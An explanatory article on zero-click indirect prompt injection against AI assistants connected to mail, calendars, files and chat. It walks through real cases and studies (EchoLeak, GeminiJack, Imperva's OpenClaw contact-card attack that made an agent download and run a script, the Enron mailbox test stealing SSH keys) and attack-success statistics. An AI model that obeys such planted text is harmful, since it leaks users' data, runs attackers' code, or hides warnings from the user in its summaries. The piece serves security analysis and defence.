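# Zero-click attacks on personal AI assistants that read mail, calendars and documents

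## What a personal AI assistant can reach, and what zero-click means

A personal AI assistant is a language model connected to one person's mail, calendar, files or computer, able to read them and often to act on them. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can all work this way. Much of what such an assistant reads comes from other people, including strangers, since anyone can send an email or a meeting invitation or put up a web page. Untrusted content is text that someone other than the user or the provider could have written. An attacker can hide instructions in it, and the assistant may carry them out using the user's access to private data. An attack is zero-click if the victim never has to click, open or approve the attacker's item. The first widely known case was EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers at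 Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025.

The damage depends mostly on what the assistant is allowed to do. It ranges from a false summary to a stranger running programs on the user's computer.

### The path of a request

Suppose an office worker asks Copilot for a summary of today's mail. According to a Microsoft guide for administrators, Copilot looks for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the interface that gives software access to a user's emails, chats and documents. It adds the text it finds to the request and sends both to the language model. The model writes a reply, which Copilot returns to the app the worker was using.

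Microsoft calls the lookup step grounding. According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*, the added text can come from the user's work data, the web, and whatever the user attaches. A program called the orchestrator runs the whole sequence. It also coordinates safety checks and logs each exchange, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*.

Software, rather than the worker, selects the emails that go into the model's input. Microsoft 365 takes in 90 billion emails and 15 billion Teams messages a week, by Microsoft's count (Spataro, 2026, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*). A layer called Work IQ picks out what is relevant to the task, so a stranger's email can reach the model even if the worker never opened it.

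A summary may need only a reply. Other requests need tools, which are operations the model can call, such as searching mail, sending a message or running a command. To use a tool, the model writes a tool request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input as text. The model then writes another tool request or a final reply. Finding an invoice and forwarding it to the accounts department may take several rounds of this loop, and each round can bring in more text that a stranger wrote.

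Microsoft stresses that Copilot can access only what the signed-in user is allowed to see. That rule stops a junior employee from using Copilot to read the chief executive's files. It does little against planted text, because the assistant processes that text within the user's session and can read, on the attacker's behalf, whatever the user can read.

### Indirect prompt injection

The model receives the request as one long run of text containing the provider's standing rules, the worker's question and the retrieved emails. Software can label the emails as material to summarise, but the labels are text too. The model splits everything into tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one.

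David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in the Centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. In the post's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model treats that line as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

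In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the system writes text that the system later processes, and the model treats it as an instruction. The direct form requires the attacker to type into the system. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. David C thinks the comparison does harm, because SQL injection has a proper fix. A programmer can send the command and the user's text to the database separately (a "parameterised query"), and the database will then never run the text, whatever it contains. A language model has no separate channel for data. Developers can make injection harder by training models to give their real instructions priority,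 marking which passages are data, or scanning for attacks, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away in the way SQL injection largely has. Better models could weaken that forecast, but the account of the mechanism is sound either way.

David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with higher privileges into acting for them. A mail assistant fits this description well because it holds the user's privileges, and a stranger with none can put a request in front of it by sending an email. Under this view, designers estimating harm should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to any tool the model can call.

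### The kinds of assistant

By that rule, two products built on the same model can carry very different risks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviews 116 papers, traces the difference to what surrounds the model. A bare model takes one input and gives one output. An agent, meaning a system that plans and acts over many steps, also keeps memory between sessions and calls tools, and both give an attacker more to target. Steps that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. For example, an agent that is allowed to search the mailbox and open web addresses can use the two together to send a private email out of the company. Chu overstates the safety of a bare model in writing that filters on input and output cover it, because, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endlessly many ways to get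 past a filter.

**Office assistants** run on the provider's computers, inside the suite that already holds the user's mail and documents. Microsoft has reorganised its assistants more than once, so the names in older security reports no longer match the menus. As of November 2026, the Copilot app opens on Home, which combines Chat, for questions, and Cowork, for whole tasks. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, updated in August 2026, Cowork can write and send email, manage the calendar and OneDrive files, click and type on websites, and run requests on a schedule. It cannot reach files on the user's own device.

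Cowork's confirmation steps require the user to approve payments, messages to other people, transfers of personal information to outside websites, and account changes before the assistant makes them. For scheduled tasks, however, Copilot may collect these approvals during setup so that the task can run unattended. The user then approves a kind of action before the emails that will shape it have arrived. Microsoft warns that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions" and leaves the user responsible for what it does.

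Two newer features do more of the reading without being asked. Microsoft (2026) announced at the end of November that Cowork can go through a user's email, meetings and Teams chats and suggest tasks, such as answering a thread that is waiting for a reply. *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026) describes Autopilot, formerly called Scout, as an always-on agent that runs in the cloud with its own identity and memory and keeps working while its user is away. Both are still limited to customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, where Autopilot began rolling out on 17 November.

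Google's counterpart is Gemini in Workspace. Google lists an AI Inbox that picks out priorities, summaries that appear when the user opens a long email thread, answers drawn from a search of the mailbox, and similar help in Drive, Docs and Chat. Workspace Studio lets people build automated workflows in which Gemini handles some steps. Most of these features read and draft but leave sending to the user.

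In October 2026 Google announced an agent for business customers, available at launch only in a private preview. *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) reports that it completes multi-step tasks across Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365 without constant input from the user. It can also write and run code, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code*. These agents get their own Gmail accounts, according to *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026), so a stranger could email an agent directly unless an administrator restricts who can write to its account.

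**Chat assistants with connectors**, such as ChatGPT and Claude, start with no access to the user's private accounts. The user adds connectors, which let the assistant use outside services such as Gmail or Google Drive. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. A mailbox connector gives the assistant both private data and text written by strangers, and if it can also send mail, it provides a way for that data to leave the account. Users choose which connectors to add, so two people with the same subscription can face quite different risks. Both assistants can run code on the provider's computers, and Anthropic's desktop app can also give Claude access to files and programs on the user's own machine.

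**AI browsers** are web browsers with a built-in assistant. Perplexity released one called Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI followed with Atlas in October. The assistant reads the open page and can click and type for the user on sites where the user is already logged in. An ordinary browser prevents a page on one site from reading the user's mail on another, but an assistant that works across all the tabs can carry information between sites.

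**Self-hosted agents** run on a machine the user controls. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source program. Users send it requests from a messaging app, and depending on their settings, it can read and change files, use a browser and run commands with the user's own permissions. The user, rather than a provider, decides which actions need approval and whether there is a barrier around the commands, often by leaving the settings unchanged. Constantin reports that Autopilot grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, and the Microsoft executive Jacob Andreou said that the freedom that makes long-running agents good also makes them "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

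### Zero-click, one-click and unauthenticated

The word "zero-click" comes from attacks on phones. In June 2023 the Russian security firm Kaspersky announced that it had found spyware on its employees' iPhones, in a campaign it named Operation Triangulation. The attackers sent an iMessage with an attachment. The phone processed the attachment without showing the message to its owner, and flaws in the phone's software let the attackers' code run. The spyware could then copy messages and passwords and record conversations. The attack was zero-click because the owner didn't have to do anything for it to work. A one-click attack needs the victim to follow a link or open an item, so a careful person may avoid it.

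Zero-click attacks on phones and on assistants differ in what the attacker needs. Operation Triangulation, which targeted iPhones, used four previously unknown flaws and undocumented features of Apple's processors. An attacker can plant an instruction for an assistant in ordinary prose, which the assistant reads as part of its normal work, although getting data out afterwards has sometimes required a software flaw as well.

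Attacks also differ in what the victim does. Some begin when the message arrives, because the assistant processes new mail automatically. In others, the message sits in the mailbox until the user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of the day's mail. Researchers call both zero-click because the victim doesn't interact with the attacker's message in either case. The term is arguably less exact for the second kind, since the attack depends on the user asking a question that brings up the message, which may never happen. But advice to avoid suspicious links doesn't help that user either.

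Security reports often describe an attack as "unauthenticated", meaning that the attacker does not have to log in to anything. To reach an assistant that reads mail, an attacker needs only the user's address, because email accepts messages from anyone, subject to spam filters. Many calendars accept invitations the same way. Internal company chat is different, because the sender normally needs an account there. Making the user log in does not stop outsiders from sending content to the assistant. Copilot applies an organisation's multifactor authentication, for instance, but this only confirms the identity of the person asking for a summary and does not verify who wrote the emails being summarised.

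### How security reports grade the damage

A reported software flaw may receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score is higher if an attacker can attack over a network, needs no account and needs no action from the victim, so a zero-click, unauthenticated attack rates high on these measures, whatever damage it does. CVSS doesn't measure how often a model follows a planted instruction, so a flaw that works on one attempt in fifty can get the same score as one that works every time.

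The most serious common outcome is remote code execution, in which a remote attacker gets a machine to run commands or programs of the attacker's choice. The attacker then no longer needs to act through the model. The term needs care with assistants because many of them run code as a normal service, and a planted instruction may influence what they run. How bad that is depends on the sandbox, which limits the files, programs and networks that running code can reach. The Code section of Microsoft's Copilot app, which builds small programs from a plain description, runs them in a sandbox. Hostile code in a well-built sandbox on a provider's server can reach the current task's files and perhaps little else, whereas on a laptop with no sandbox it can reach saved passwords, the documents folder and any company system the laptop is logged in to.

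## How a stranger's text reaches the assistant

To plant an instruction, an attacker first has to get text into something the assistant can read, such as a mailbox or a shared folder. Some event then has to make the software copy that text into the model's input before the model can act on it. Getting text into a mailbox is easy, but the second step depends on what the user asks and how the assistant is set up, which the attacker usually doesn't control.

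### The ways in

Email is the most open route, since anyone with the address can send a message. Copilot can search a worker's mailbox from the start, but ChatGPT needs a connector first. The choice of connectors keeps growing. OpenAI added iCloud Mail and Calendar on 27 October, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

The user may see only part of what arrives. Emails and web pages use the same formatting language, so a sender can include text that the screen doesn't show but the assistant's software still extracts. Attacks can also work without hidden text. In a test described by The Hacker News, the security firm Varonis gave an OpenClaw agent a mailbox of invented business data. A plain email with no hidden text, sent from an outside address and signed with a team leader's name, led the agent to forward mock access keys and login details.

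A stranger needs only the user's email address to send a calendar invitation. Depending on the user's settings, the invitation may appear in the calendar before the user responds. The calendar shows a title and a time, and most people have no reason to open the description, which can hold several paragraphs. When the user asks what is on this week, the assistant may receive the description along with the title. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes planting instructions for Gemini in Google Calendar invitations.

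Google Drive and OneDrive let people share files across organisations, although administrators can block this. A shared file can sit unopened in the user's list for months, and an assistant that searches everything the user is allowed to open may find it without the user knowing it exists. Anyone with editing rights can also change a file after the user has read it.

Anyone can publish a web page, and many sites let strangers add comments or reviews to other people's pages. Assistants fetch pages when a request needs the web, and an AI browser reads whichever page is open. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that the AI browser Comet would follow instructions planted in a Reddit comment when the user asked for a summary of the page. Pages also contain notes in their code that browsers don't display. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues,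 2026) uses such a note as its example of a hidden instruction. The agent receives the note with the rest of the page's code, but a person looking at the page doesn't see it. Asking a person to check the source before the agent acts therefore helps only if the checking screen shows everything the agent received.

Company chat requires an account, which keeps out most strangers but not a dishonest colleague or someone who has taken over a colleague's account. Some systems trust colleagues' messages and restrict only what outsiders' text can cause, so these attackers avoid the restrictions. In 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed that Slack's own AI assistant could pick up a planted message even from a public channel the victim had never joined.

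Personal messaging apps are more open, because a stranger may need only a phone number or username to send a message. OpenClaw therefore lets its user keep an allowlist of people whose messages the agent will accept. The Hacker News reports that five of OpenClaw's chat extensions, including those for Slack and Microsoft Teams, matched people against that list by display name, so a stranger could get onto the list by changing their own name. OpenClaw has patched all five.

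### Contact cards, location pins and other forgotten fields

Besides its main text, a message can carry the name on a shared contact, the label on a location pin or the description of a chat channel. Few people think of these fields as places to write instructions, and some of OpenClaw's developers evidently overlooked the possibility until 2026.

In June 2026 the security firm Imperva published *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*. The researcher Yohann Sillam tested what happened when an OpenClaw user received a contact from a stranger and passed it to the agent, perhaps to look up the person's business. The contact's name contained an instruction. Messaging apps cut long names short on the screen, so the user saw an ordinary name. OpenClaw, however, wrote the full name into the prompt, with no reliable sign of where the name ended and the user's own message resumed.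 The model, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, treated the instruction as part of the user's request, then downloaded a script from Imperva's server and ran it.

The script only created an empty file as proof. But the agent had used its permission to run commands on the user's machine, and a real attacker could have put anything in the script. The same approach worked through a vCard (a standard contact file) and the label on a location pin. It failed when Sillam hid the instruction in an image, likely because developers have trained models on many examples of that better-known attack. Imperva reports demonstrations but gives no success rate, so it isn't clear how reliably the attack worked.

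Before version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw marked text fetched from the web as untrusted, but not contacts and locations. The new version takes contact names, vCard fields and location labels out of the main prompt and passes them to the model separately, as structured data labelled untrusted. This is an improvement because the name no longer runs into the user's own words, but it still depends on the model treating the labelled text as untrusted. Imperva found similar handling of these fields in other assistants, which it doesn't name.

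In OpenClaw up to version 2026.2.2, a Slack channel's topic and description could end up in the system prompt, the part of the input that holds the standing rules, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail* (2026). Text that other people could edit then had more authority than an ordinary message. OpenClaw also logged the details that a connecting program supplied about itself without checking them, according to PointGuard AI's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw Creates Indirect Prompt Injection Risk*. An assistant that later read the log to track down a fault would have read those details too. OpenClaw patched both flaws in February.

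### What makes the assistant read it

A stranger's text can reach the assistant in three ways. The software may process an item automatically when it arrives. It may retrieve the item while working on an unrelated request, as when the user asks about a contract and the search brings up a stranger's email. Or the user may ask the assistant to deal with that item, as in Imperva's tests.

Processing on arrival suits the attacker best, because the attacker chooses the moment and can try repeatedly. An assistant that reads every incoming email is poorly protected even if its model obeys only one planted email in fifty. With retrieval, the attacker has to wait for a request that brings up the text. EchoLeak worked through retrieval. So did ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's research mode with a connected Gmail account, and GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise that could start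 from a shared document, an invitation or an email.

If the user has to give the item to the assistant, the attacker must first persuade the user to do it. Imperva's contact card is therefore hardly zero-click in the usual sense, although the victim could not see the instruction. Caution about strangers' files and contacts helps somewhat against this trigger but very little against the other two.

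New features are moving assistants towards processing text as soon as it arrives. The clearest example is a mail hook, which starts a run of the agent whenever a new email arrives. OpenClaw offers one for Gmail, and its *Gmail PubSub triggers* recommends having a separate, sandboxed reader with almost no tools process the emails. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced a similar feature that lets ChatGPT users set up automations that start when something changes in a connected app, such as when new information appears in a chat channel.

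A scheduled task runs at a set time, so it may read a planted email only a few hours later than a mail hook would. If the task is "summarise my new mail every morning", the assistant will read the stranger's email by the next morning, whether or not the user is at the computer. Gemini Spark, an always-on agent Google announced in May, accepts both recurring tasks and triggers, according to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). Google designed it to ask before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending email.

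With proactive briefings, the assistant also decides what is worth reading. Google's Daily Brief, announced at the same time, gathers urgent updates from Gmail and upcoming events from Calendar in the background once the user opts in. OpenAI's comparable feature, Pulse, could read Gmail and Google Calendar in the background if the user turned on those connections, which were off by default, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*. The company is replacing Pulse with scheduled tasks.

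OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that it launched in September, also review connected apps between conversations. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports that this background work is read-only, which limits what a planted instruction can do at that moment but doesn't keep it out of the model's input. A dot can also propose actions based on what it reads. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, describes a tester whose dot noticed an invoice he had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it after he approved. A planted email might prompt a proposal in the same way, and unless OpenAI's own checks had already stopped it, the user's approval would be the last safeguard.

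Google says that Gemini's background tasks do not read email "indiscriminately" and work under the user's direction. But the user consents to the task without approving each email, so someone who asks Gemini to sort all incoming messages has directed it to read whatever strangers send.

### Retrieval as a filter

An attacker's email can affect the assistant only if the software retrieves it. This condition is easy to overlook because most laboratory tests of prompt injection start with the planted text already in the model's input.

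Many assistants search by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software does the same with the user's question, scores every stored text by its similarity to the question, usually with a measure called cosine similarity, and passes the few highest-scoring texts to the language model. If the software keeps five texts, a planted email reaches the model only if it scores higher than the fifth-best genuine text. An email that consists mainly of orders to an assistant won't score well for a question about travel expenses.

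In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues asked whether planted text would be retrieved in realistic conditions. They used 11 standard test collections of documents and questions, covering subjects such as finance, medicine and fact-checking. The collections ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For 100 questions in each collection, they added one malicious text per question and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

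Planted text with no special preparation never came up in searches of any of the collections. Adding a short run of words, chosen to raise the text's ranking for the question being asked, made it come up almost every time on seven collections. On harder ones, such as the 8.8-million-document MS MARCO, it typically came up more than 80% of the time once the added run was somewhat longer. The size of the collection made no visible difference.

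Whether the planted text was retrieved depended on how strongly genuine documents competed with it. In the medical collection NFCorpus, the fifth-best genuine document scored about 0.64 on average, and the planted text was always retrieved. In MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document averaged about 0.75 for questions where the attack worked and 0.82 where it failed. This suggests that a mailbox full of genuine messages about a deal gives some protection when the user asks about the deal, and less when the user asks about a topic few messages cover.

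Using a better embedding model for search didn't stop the attack. The researchers tried eight embedding models on one collection of financial questions, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, and the attack succeeded almost every time against all of them. But the attacker had to know or guess which model the target used. Text prepared for a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, while text prepared for OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average against the others.

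The attacker also knew the question in advance, which matters more because a stranger rarely knows what someone will ask an assistant next week. But the guess doesn't have to be exact. Rewording the question reduced retrieval by less than 10% on most collections. Two other defences at the search stage, filtering out unnatural text and masking random words, also gave no lasting protection.

To test the whole attack, Chang, Bao and colleagues used one employee's mailbox from the Enron emails, a large set of real company mail made public after the firm collapsed. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions the employee might ask, planted one email for each question, and repeated every test five times. The assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and could search mail, send mail, look up contacts and run code.

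In one arrangement, where several GPT-4o agents divided the work, attacks stole SSH keys in 80% of attempts. These keys are files that let their holder log in to other computers. When a single GPT-4o agent did everything, the success rate was 2% to 4%. The researchers suggest that the group was more vulnerable because the agent running the code received only a request from another agent, never the email behind it. A single agent was enough for less serious attacks, and sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in more than 90% of attempts.

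GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current model would behave after reading a planted email. The retrieval result should remain valid for longer, because the embedding model ranks the text and a more careful language model wouldn't change that ranking. Its main weakness is that the tests covered only search by embeddings. Many commercial systems also match keywords or re-rank the results with a second model, so the near-perfect figures may not apply to Copilot or Gemini.

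Some requests don't rely on similarity. "Summarise today's mail" selects by date, so any message that arrived today may be included, whatever it is about. Chang, Bao and colleagues criticise earlier studies for having the user ask about the latest email, which guaranteed that the model would read the planted one. The criticism is fair for an assistant that answers questions about an archive, but less so for one that prepares a morning digest, because its user wants it to read the latest email.

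The table sorts the publicly documented cases by how the text gets in and what triggers the attack. An attack that could start in several ways appears more than once. Most cases are in the middle column, probably because until recently few assistants read anything as soon as it arrived.

| Way in | Processed on arrival | Retrieved during another request | User hands over the item |
|---|---|---|---|
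| Email | OpenClaw mail hook | EchoLeak; ShadowLeak; GeminiJack; Enron mailbox test | – |
| Calendar invitation | – | *Invitation Is All You Need*; GeminiJack | – |
| Shared document | – | GeminiJack | – |
| Web page | – | – | Comet page summary |
| Chat message | – | Slack AI | – |
| Contact name, vCard or location label | – | – | OpenClaw contact cards and location pins |
| Channel description | – | OpenClaw Slack description flaw | – |

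## How often assistants obey planted instructions

A model that receives a planted email may still ignore the instructions in it. Researchers measure the risk with the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the assistant did what the attacker wanted. Careful teams can get very different rates for the same model because they choose who writes the attacks, how many tries the attacker gets and what the assistant can do.

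### Why the same model gets different rates

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, followed planted instructions in 0.5% of attempts in a large public competition. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single attack got through 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The competition's figure is an average over all attempts, including beginners' first efforts, whereas The Decoder describes the benchmark's attacks as "very strong".

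How often attacks succeed also depends on the task and the safeguards. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

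The attacker's effort is harder to standardise. Some tests replay a fixed list of attacks, which developers can train a model to resist. Others let a person or a program revise each attack after it fails. Anthropic says human security researchers consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks. A low success rate for an automated attacker is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same rate for skilled people.

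An assistant that refused every request would obey 0% of planted instructions, so a good test also measures how many of the user's tasks the assistant completes.

### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan ran it with AI companies and with UK and US government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

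Each of the 41 scenarios gave the agent an ordinary user request and one place, such as the body of an email, where the participant could insert text. In 18 scenarios the agent called tools for jobs like shopping or managing appointments, in 15 it worked on software, and in eight it clicked and typed on a screen. In one scenario, a user asked about urgent emails. The participant controlled a marketing email and had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of the summary. If this worked, the user would see a normal summary and miss the deadline.

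As in that example, most attacks had to do harm and stay hidden. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final reply concealed the attack. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

The published rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because the concealment rule excludes attempts in which the assistant's reply shows signs of the attack. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest published rate, 8.5%, but it took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Its reply showed some sign of the attack in roughly half of those. Concealment matters less once an attacker has the file, so the 16% figure is arguably more relevant for data theft.

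Attacks succeeded at least some of the time against all 13 models. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5% of attempts, and two smaller Claude models had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. But participants still succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, see the agent's response and revise the text before submitting it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% across the whole competition. Dividing by the 67,634 formal submissions would give 12.8%.

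More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation could easily have been due to chance. How a company trains its models seems to matter more. The comparison is not perfectly even, because only three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. An attacker who finds a text that works on the most resistant model can therefore expect it to work widely, without knowing which assistant the victim uses. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5. Across all 2,679 attacks, the success rate was 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against Gemini 2.5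 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. The participants did have large advantages over a stranger sending an email, since they could read the whole conversation, knew exactly which action to cause, and saw at once whether an attack had worked. But the rates also average in many unskilled attempts, and Gray Swan's benchmark produced a figure about nine times higher for Opus 4.5, so I would be wary of treating 0.5% as a ceiling for an expert attacker.

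### What companies report for newer models

The models in the competition date from 2025. Companies publish results for newer models in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls the model more resistant than Opus 5 without mentioning similar performance.

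The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives two July results from Opus 5's system card. When Opus 5 worked as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software, attacks failed in all 129 scenarios. In a more general prompt injection test by Gray Swan, which allowed 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it doesn't establish a rate of zero. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still include no successes about one time in 20. The result also comes from a browser agent with Anthropic's protections, so it may not hold for an assistant that reads mail through a connector.

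Cheaper models matter too, because a company that wants to sort every incoming email has a reason to use a fast, inexpensive one. Anthropic's budget model got better at ignoring planted instructions in October with Claude Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026).

These figures can't be compared with the competition's because the attacks and rules were different. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts therefore doesn't show that it is more vulnerable than Opus 4.5, whose rate in the competition was 0.5%. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is sounder because both models faced the same test. The rate fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

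### One message or a hundred

An attacker can send more than one email. If each message independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* messages fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 0.5% chance per message, the chance of at least one success is about 39% after 100 messages and passes 50% at 139.

This calculation assumes that every message reaches the model. If the assistant's search brings up only one planted email in five, the chance per message sent falls to 0.1%.

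| Messages sent | Chance of at least one success if the model reads all of them | Chance if the model reads one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 39% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 63% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula that assumes they are is close for a few attempts but much too high for many. Gray Swan measured a 4.7% attack success rate for one attempt against Opus 4.5. From that rate, the formula predicts that 38% of attacks succeed within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

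The likely reason is that some situations are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible. Suppose half of all mailboxes are completely safe and each message has a 1% chance of success in the other half. The average chance per message is 0.5%, but after 100 messages the attacker has succeeded in about 32% of mailboxes, compared with 39% if every mailbox had the same 0.5% chance. The figure can never pass 50%, however many messages arrive. Sending the same text again also adds less than sending a new one, because a model that ignored it once will often ignore it again. The result can still change between attempts, since a model's output is partly random. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed.

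An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. An attacker sending emails to a stranger gets less feedback than the participants did, but can practise on their own account with the same assistant.

An attacker who doesn't care who the victims are can expect the same number of them whether or not the attempts are independent. Sending one message to each of 10,000 people, with an average success rate of 0.5%, produces 50 expected victims either way. Correlation between the attempts affects only how much the number varies from one campaign to the next. A success rate that sounds reassuring to one user can therefore still be a serious problem for a provider with millions of users.

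### Nine ways in which planted instructions differ

An attack success rate covers only the kinds of attack tested. In *The Devil is in the Context*, published in November 2026, Chang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the Enron mailbox test) describe nine ways planted instructions differ. They chose each one because it changes what a defence has to look for or where it has to act.

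| What differs | The two kinds |
|---|---|
| Source | The system distrusts the source, or trusts it |
| Number of pieces | One text holds the whole attack, or several texts each hold a part |
| Visibility | The user can see the instruction, or can't |
| Readability | A person can read it directly, or has to decode or translate it |
| Condition | It applies at once, or only if something else happens |
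| Lasting change | It affects the current session, or changes the assistant's memory or settings |
| Topic | It has nothing to do with the user's request, or concerns the same subject |
| Effect | It changes which actions the assistant takes, or only the content of actions and replies |
| The user's task | It spoils the task, or lets the assistant finish it correctly |

Whether an assistant should follow an instruction in a document sometimes depends on what the user asked for as well as on the text. If a document contains a request to send a finished report to some address, an assistant asked to summarise the document should treat that request as part of the content to summarise. The same request is a legitimate instruction if the user has asked the assistant to do what the document says.

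The team sorted the attacks in nine existing benchmarks by these properties. Most benchmarks concentrate on plain, visible instructions that sit in one place, apply at once and leave no lasting change. The team also looked at pairs of properties, such as hidden and conditional. Of 144 possible pairs, 19 appeared in none of the benchmarks, including 15 of the 36 pairs made up entirely of the less common kinds. The number of attacks in a benchmark is a poor measure of how many of these combinations it covers. LLMail-Inject, for example, contains 208,095 attack texts but only four attack scenarios, all against an email assistant.

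In a small experiment, researchers took 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, with one planted instruction for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 instructions and completed every task. The researchers then had another model rewrite the cases so that each instruction was conditional, concerned the same subject as the user's request and changed only the content of the assistant's output, for example by making it report the wrong total for an invoice. The rewritten attacks succeeded in seven of the 40 cases, or 17.5%. Meta's SecAlign-70B, an open model specially trained to resist prompt injection, had the same attack success rates on both sets.

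This experiment shows that a model can score 0% on a respected benchmark and still fail on fairly modest variations of the same attacks. We can't tell from it which of the nine properties matters most, because the rewriting changed three of them together. The rewriting could also change the user's request, which might help explain the failures. Seven out of 40 is a rough measurement, and the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 32%. Across four defences added to GPT-5.6-Luna, the rate on the rewritten cases ranged from 2.5% to 20%, but with the defence that had the lowest rate, the assistant finished only 27.5% of its tasks.

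### Requests that look legitimate

Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The assistant should help if the approval is real, but the email is an attack if the sender made it up. The wording is identical in both cases, so even an assistant that reads very well can't tell them apart from the text alone.

A mail assistant that let nothing in an email influence its actions would ignore genuine approvals as well as planted instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) uses cases like this to challenge the usual view of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data, which suggests that a safe assistant would ignore instructions in emails.

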